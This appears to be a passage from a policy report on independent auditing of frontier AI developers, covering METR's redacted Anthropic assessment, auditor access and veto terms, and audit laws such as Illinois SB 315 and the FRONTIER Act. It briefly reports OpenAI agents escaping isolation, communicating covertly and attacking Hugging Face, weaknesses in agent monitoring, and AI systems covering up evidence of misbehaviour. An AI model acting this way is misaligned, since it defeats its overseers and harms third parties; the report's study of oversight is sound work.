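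The rules do not require METR to say whether the missing evidence makes the risk look larger or smaller, and sometimes METR may be unable to say so without revealing the evidence. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what the company had asked it to remove.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the hardest case so far, because the evidence that would settle the question could also help competitors. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They studied internal records, but Brinsa notes that they did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

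The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

> growth rate after ÷ growth rate before ≈ 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8)

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in 22.8 months, which METR describes as roughly two years. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 18 months or almost 34 months.

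The real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

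The published benchmark analysis is therefore compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling. METR's overall judgment was that the pace had about doubled, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. That judgment also rests on evidence outsiders cannot see. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below combines Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's account of its redactions with passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

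| Subject | In the public version | Missing from the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Data METR received | A summarized list | The detailed description |
| Improvements in training methods | That METR saw historical data on them | METR's estimates of the progress |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times | Details of the possible obstacles |
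| Future models | That METR saw forecasts for one | The forecasts |
| AI's share of the speed-up | A majority, perhaps 80%, by METR's own guess | Figures for each stage of training |

This table shows which conclusions to trust least. The finding about obstacles matters most for the future, and METR was not confident in it even with the full evidence.

METR also reported the limits of its access. The interviews had a broad scope agreed in advance but left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. Outsiders can't tell whether the answer would have been embarrassing, but they at least know to ask because METR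 disclosed the change. An auditor could make such changes easier to spot by publishing its questions before it starts.

### The August report in two versions

The same November work showed how a developer can mislead readers without redacting anything. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated more firmly than the private version that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Readers could not tell that anything was missing, because the sentence was complete.

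METR compared the versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is obvious, so a difference in wording that seems minor to a general reader can matter a great deal to anyone checking whether the company kept its promises.

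Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and METR's correction appeared on November 5, so for almost twelve weeks the public had only the firmer statement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

An auditor who holds both versions can catch this by comparing them sentence by sentence for confidence as well as content. Suppose DoseHelper's developer publishes "fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong", but the private version gives a best estimate of 1 in 1,100 and adds that 1 in 500 is plausible. The auditor should insist that the developer publish the best estimate and the range, which reveal no trade secret. The auditor should compare the versions before publication, while the developer can still change the sentence.

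### The case for the redactions and the case against them

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that helping other companies go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. He called this a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, but that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

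The argument for secrecy is strongest for descriptions of methods. If one change to training had doubled the pace, publishing that change could easily do more harm than good. The argument is weaker for overall figures, which reveal less about how to copy the result. But a breakdown by stage of training might still show competitors where to look, so outsiders can't assume that Anthropic could safely have published every number.

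Anthropic's safety argument also serves its commercial interest, which makes the argument hard to check. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. McCandlish points out that METR's assessment began before that program and is separate from it. Even so, the public received the conclusions but only a minority of the best evidence.

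Brinsa quotes METR as objecting that this leaves the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's admission that the report does not achieve transparency about evidence. Readers can't weigh the hidden material themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere.

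Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardized claims about this that an auditor could verify. An accountant can keep a client's invoices private because other accountants know what a competent colleague would have done with them. By contrast, METR says much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

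This objection is stronger than a general complaint about secrecy because a second expert might have read the same evidence and arrived at 1.4 instead of 2, and the redactions prevent anyone from finding out. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from METR's description of the evidence as ambiguous.

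According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is one modest reason to trust the result. Evidence that changes a skeptic's mind is usually better than evidence that confirms a reviewer's existing view, though the reader still has to take the reviewer's word for what it expected.

METR is also poorly placed to contest redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize companies could affect its future access to them. A second reader who needs nothing from Anthropic could help. A regulator with security clearance could read all of the about 100 pages METR submitted and publish only whether each redaction passes the four tests. Mowshowitz goes further and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

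### Who can stop a report

In November, Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, included detailed results, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

OpenAI kept to the informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material, but METR was right to warn that this was not formal oversight. A company is most likely to break an informal understanding when the findings are bad, which is when the public most needs them.

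With an honest auditor and the same invented values as in the hospital's earlier calculation, 72.5% of audits end favorably and 27.5% unfavorably. If the developer vetoes every unfavorable report and no others, a favorable report raises the hospital's confidence from 0.70 to 0.92, the same as it would without a veto.

A missing report is much harder to interpret when the hospital doesn't know whether an audit took place. If it knows that one did, it should put the chance that the claim is true at 0.13, the same as if it had read the unfavorable report. If it knows only that half of all developers commission audits, the chance is about 0.58, because the developer may never have been audited. The veto hides an unfavorable result mainly when the audit is secret, so an auditor who has to accept a veto should at least announce the audit on the day it starts.

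This calculation assumes that the auditor writes the same report whether or not it can be vetoed. But an auditor may soften a finding to get it published, which makes favorable reports less credible too.

Some contracts in effect give the developer a veto over what the auditor publishes. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means everything the company has not already published, the clause covers nearly all that an auditor learns and much of what it concludes. A better clause would let the developer remove specific facts for listed reasons, but never the conclusion, the auditor's level of confidence or the notice that something was removed. It would also set a deadline after which the auditor could publish.

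Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI comes close to this in most respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

The rule on interviews is more restrictive. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the engineer's word is the only evidence, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm a statement against OpenAI's own interest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken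 gossip, but it also makes employees' testimony hardest to publish when the records are poor.

### When a conclusion expires

Readers who find an old report need to know whether it still applies, and the simplest way to show them is to tie each conclusion to a date and a version. In March, METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

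An auditor's conclusion can also cover systems that do not exist yet. METR notes that Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report applied its argument to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and to future models within a specified scope. The auditor then does not have to start again after every minor release, but the limits on which changes are covered have to be measurable. For DoseHelper, the auditor might accept spelling corrections in the drug database without a new test, but require one whenever a dose changes.

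Small changes can together break a claim even when each one is unlikely to. If a developer makes 30 changes and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the claim, the claim has about a 55% chance of surviving them all. A rule that ends a conclusion only after a "major" update doesn't account for this, so the auditor should also limit the number of minor updates.

Configuration drift, such as a changed tool or filter, can make findings out of date before they are published. METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents on October 22, but according to Bot Mutiny, their findings described the system as it existed on or before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. When the report was published, it was probably too pessimistic about the old weaknesses, and it could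 not cover any introduced since July.

Fast progress also makes conclusions go out of date sooner. METR's finding that the risk was low applied to the models Anthropic had on July 15. By the time METR published it in November, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. If a safety argument relies on a model's limited abilities and would have held for a year at the old pace, it would hold for little more than six months at 1.9 times that pace.

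Sometimes a conclusion turns out to have been wrong from the start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to change an earlier risk rating, although nothing new had happened to the models. In such cases the auditor should withdraw the conclusion and explain why, because a reader who sees only "expired" will assume it was sound when signed.

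### Reviews after incidents and continuous checks

An event-triggered review starts when something happens that the earlier conclusion did not account for. One of the best-known examples is METR and Redwood's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorized way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face for several days, with hundreds of agents eventually taking part.

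They had to negotiate that investigation when it was already urgent. An audit contract can settle beforehand which events trigger an investigation, how soon the developer must report them, which records it must preserve, and who may interview staff. METR's July note on such investigations also covers how to share the findings. For DoseHelper, the triggers could be one wrong dose that injures a patient or a second wrong dose of any kind in a month. The auditor should mark the conclusion "under review" as soon as such an event occurs, because a hospital deciding whether to keep using the product can't wait for the investigation to finish.

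The developer has a reason not to report the trigger, so the hospital, its patients and the developer's staff should all be able to contact the auditor directly.

Continuous checks can reveal a decline that nobody reports. Suppose pharmacists grade 300 randomly chosen real answers every month, and two or more errors trigger a full test. If DoseHelper's failure rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, this check catches the change within one month 80% of the time and within two months 96% of the time. If the rate is still 1 in 1,000, a false alarm occurs about once every 27 months. Triggering the test after a single error would catch the change in the first month 95% of the time, but would raise a false alarm about every four months. The auditor can tolerate some false alarms if an alarm leads only to more testing.

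These checks measure only what someone chose to count. A monthly sample of doses would not reveal a new preference for a sponsor, and it would probably miss a fault that affects one patient in a million. Automated monitoring can check every answer, but the AI system might interfere with it. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that developers should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. For DoseHelper, that means immediately copying each new log entry to the auditor's own server, where neither the assistant nor its developer can delete it.

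When the auditor renews its conclusion, it should report what the developer did about the previous findings. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with downloadable weights, by publishing its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with the company's follow-up. The next report on DoseHelper could list the skipped release test, the change meant to prevent another, and the result of the auditor's attempt to release an untested version.

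## What laws and agreements now require

A hospital can write an expiry date, private staff interviews and a ban on vetoes into its contract with DoseHelper's developer. Citizens have no such contract, so they depend on the law. American law does not yet require any developer of frontier AI to have outside auditors review its safety practices. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting January 1, 2028.

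### Duties as of December 2026

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The table also includes two texts with no legal force: the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September.

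| Text | Who is covered | What must be disclosed | Outside auditor, and who chooses and pays | What is published | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents within 72 hours | Yes, yearly; the developer chooses and pays | Framework, model reports, redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
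| California SB 53 | The same thresholds | Framework, risk assessments, incidents within 15 days | No | Framework, model reports | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Framework, risk assessments, incidents within 72 hours | No | Framework, model reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027 |
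| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Not in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the developer chooses and pays | Summary of training content; under the Code, safety summaries where necessary | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
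| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems for uses such as hiring and credit, or in regulated products | Technical documents and logs, to authorities | Mostly self-assessment; some need an approved body, which the maker chooses and pays | Database entry for most listed uses | 3% of world turnover or €15 million | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for products |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; a stricter tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Framework, risk assessments, incidents within 72 hours | Yes, a yearly auditor; the top tier also needs a licensed verifier; the developer hires both | Redacted reports and summaries | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Audits at least a year after enactment |
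| White House accord | Six signatories | Nothing to the public or government | An "auditor or evaluator" that each company finds for itself | Nothing | None | September 29, 2026 |

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California or New York. California's privacy regulator has had an audit rule in effect since January 2026, but it concerns cybersecurity. The largest businesses it covers must complete their first audits by April 2028, and the auditor may be an employee. A bill before the New York State Senate would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. The developer would again hire the verifier, but could not use one of its own affiliates.

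The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to an audit, but a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026.

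None of the American texts would help the hospital much. They concern catastrophic risk, which Illinois limits to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading control. A fault in DoseHelper's drug database that killed 60 patients would probably not count. In Europe, DoseHelper might qualify as a high-risk medical product, but the AI Act's requirements for such products may not apply until August 2028.

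### The Illinois audit

The developer writes a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, limits the risks and protects its unreleased models. Each year an outside auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and public reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the required audit doesn't cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An auditor could therefore meet the requirement without checking whether the developer had reported every incident to the state.

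The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under the Illinois law, a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That break-in might still have counted under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition, so a developer would probably have to report a similar break-in to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of discovering it.

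Under the law's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two companies run a joint business group. It also does not limit how long an auditor can work for the same client. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit by its weakest part. Because the developer appoints and pays the auditor, an Illinois audit could score at most 2 out of 3 on their scale, even with perfect evidence.

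The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the law does not mention interviews or running the model. The developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking, which would make it hard for a second team to check the work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and describes and explains each redaction. The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask for the report, the law entitles them to see it "with redactions", so no official has an automatic right to read the full text. Outside the company, only the auditor could then judge the redactions.

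### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill separates two questions that the Illinois audit leaves joined: whether a developer follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. A yearly auditor answers the first, under independence rules almost identical to those in Illinois. For the largest developers, a licensed verification body answers the second:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time. The report describes any limits on the verifier's access.
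2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier states whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the department reviews it and may read the original.
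5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model.

Because both receive the report at the same time, the developer cannot hold back bad news while it negotiates the wording. The department also reviews redactions, providing a second reader that METR's work at Anthropic lacked.

The bill's main weakness is that it has no general rule requiring a developer to correct a faulty framework when there is no emergency. It penalizes developers only for refusing access or failing to respond, though the department could add such a rule by regulation. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so a careless verifier could lose its license but would not have to compensate the victims.

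OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, sees auditing as one of the few subjects large developers and safety advocates already agree on.

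They agree much less about state law. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text has not appeared.

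At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches and respond to new risks faster. Keith (2026) reports both arguments in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Schruers' point matters little for these audits, because the thresholds exclude small companies. Fiefia's is stronger here, because so far only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers.

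The bill was still in committee when its sponsors last described its progress, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

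### The White House accord

Trump called the accord of September 29 "morally binding". Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which each company promises to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
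- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is useful because the auditor's findings reach people who can overrule the managers in charge of a release. But according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord does not specify what qualifies an auditor, how the auditor should test, or what the board must do about a serious finding. A company could keep every report secret and still honor the accord. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

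### Hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses AI software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

> impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

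If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

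The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly. The software's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule the human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets this definition, so an employer that gives the score slightly less weight than an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

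This discretion may also have distorted the published results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but an employer that saw a worse figure had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply. If employers did this, the public record would contain mostly good results even if every auditor was honest.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

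The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints during the first two years of enforcement, and received two. The department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Applicants can't easily complain, because those who never received a notice probably don't know that software rejected them.

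### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company pays for the audit, but the auditor must not sell it related services in the year before or the year after. The company must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer its questions. If the result is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

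The first reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. Unlike the employers in New York, the platforms could not decide for themselves that they were exempt, so the public got reports that included unfavorable findings.

The reports were hard to compare because many of the duties are vague, such as the duty to reduce "systemic risks" by reasonable and effective means. Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and auditors often built on these. Two platforms could therefore pass on the same duty by meeting different standards. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which included some of the most disputed subjects.

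Audit reports may help the Commission choose what to investigate, but a bad report does not lead directly to a fine, and the Commission still does its own investigations. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

### What the new texts have fixed

The new American texts mostly avoid New York City's worst mistake because they rely on revenue and computing power, which are easier to check than how much weight a manager gives to a score. Developers still have some discretion. They report their own computing power, and under the Illinois law they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

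Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not define them. No such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks. The developer also writes the framework by which the auditor judges it, much as the European platforms supplied their own benchmarks. Because the developer can be penalized for breaking the framework, it has a reason to promise little.

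The FRONTIER Act would have the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Under the Act's standard for verifiers, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard. One might count a possible cancer cure as a benefit, while the other might consider it too speculative. The department would have to make the standard specific enough that evidence could show a model fails it.

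Illinois law guarantees auditors access to documents. The FRONTIER Act also guarantees access to staff and systems, which an auditor would need to test a monitor or ask why two versions did not undergo their tests. The accord does not guarantee any access.

In Illinois, a bad audit report carries no penalty in itself, but it may give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about that much, so a developer could skip its first audit and lose little money, though its reputation might suffer.

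The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If Illinois detected about one in 17 violations, the rate the Comptroller's figures suggest for New York City, a $1 million penalty would cost a violator about $59,000 on average. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could reach $365 million in a year for one continuing violation, a significant sum even for a very large developer.

### Voluntary schemes and legal duties

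Voluntary schemes have moved much faster than legislation. METR had employees working inside Anthropic about two weeks after the accord, while the first Illinois audit cannot begin until 15 months after the accord. METR's access also goes well beyond the documents Illinois guarantees. If Illinois legislators had listed the required tests in 2026, some would probably be out of date by 2028.

This is a good reason to keep technical methods out of statutes, but not to make audits optional. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly because licensed verifiers, not Congress, would choose the methods. According to the National Law Review's analysis, a duty to have effective controls and independent tests is likely to remain useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model.

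The case for legally requiring audits is strongest for developers that would rather not be audited. A voluntary scheme attracts companies that expect to do well or value their reputation for safety, and any of them can leave when the findings become inconvenient. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, the terms on which a company gives auditors access are likely to matter most when the company has the most to lose from granting it.

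Local Law 144 was compulsory, yet most of the employers in the 2024 study published nothing. A weak legal duty can even do harm if it lets a developer advertise a legally required audit that examined only documents. Legislators could avoid this by writing into law the few terms that developers have most reason to resist, such as access to staff and systems, an auditor the developer did not choose, and an official who can read the full report. A regulator could then update the test methods every year, using what METR and others learn through voluntary work.
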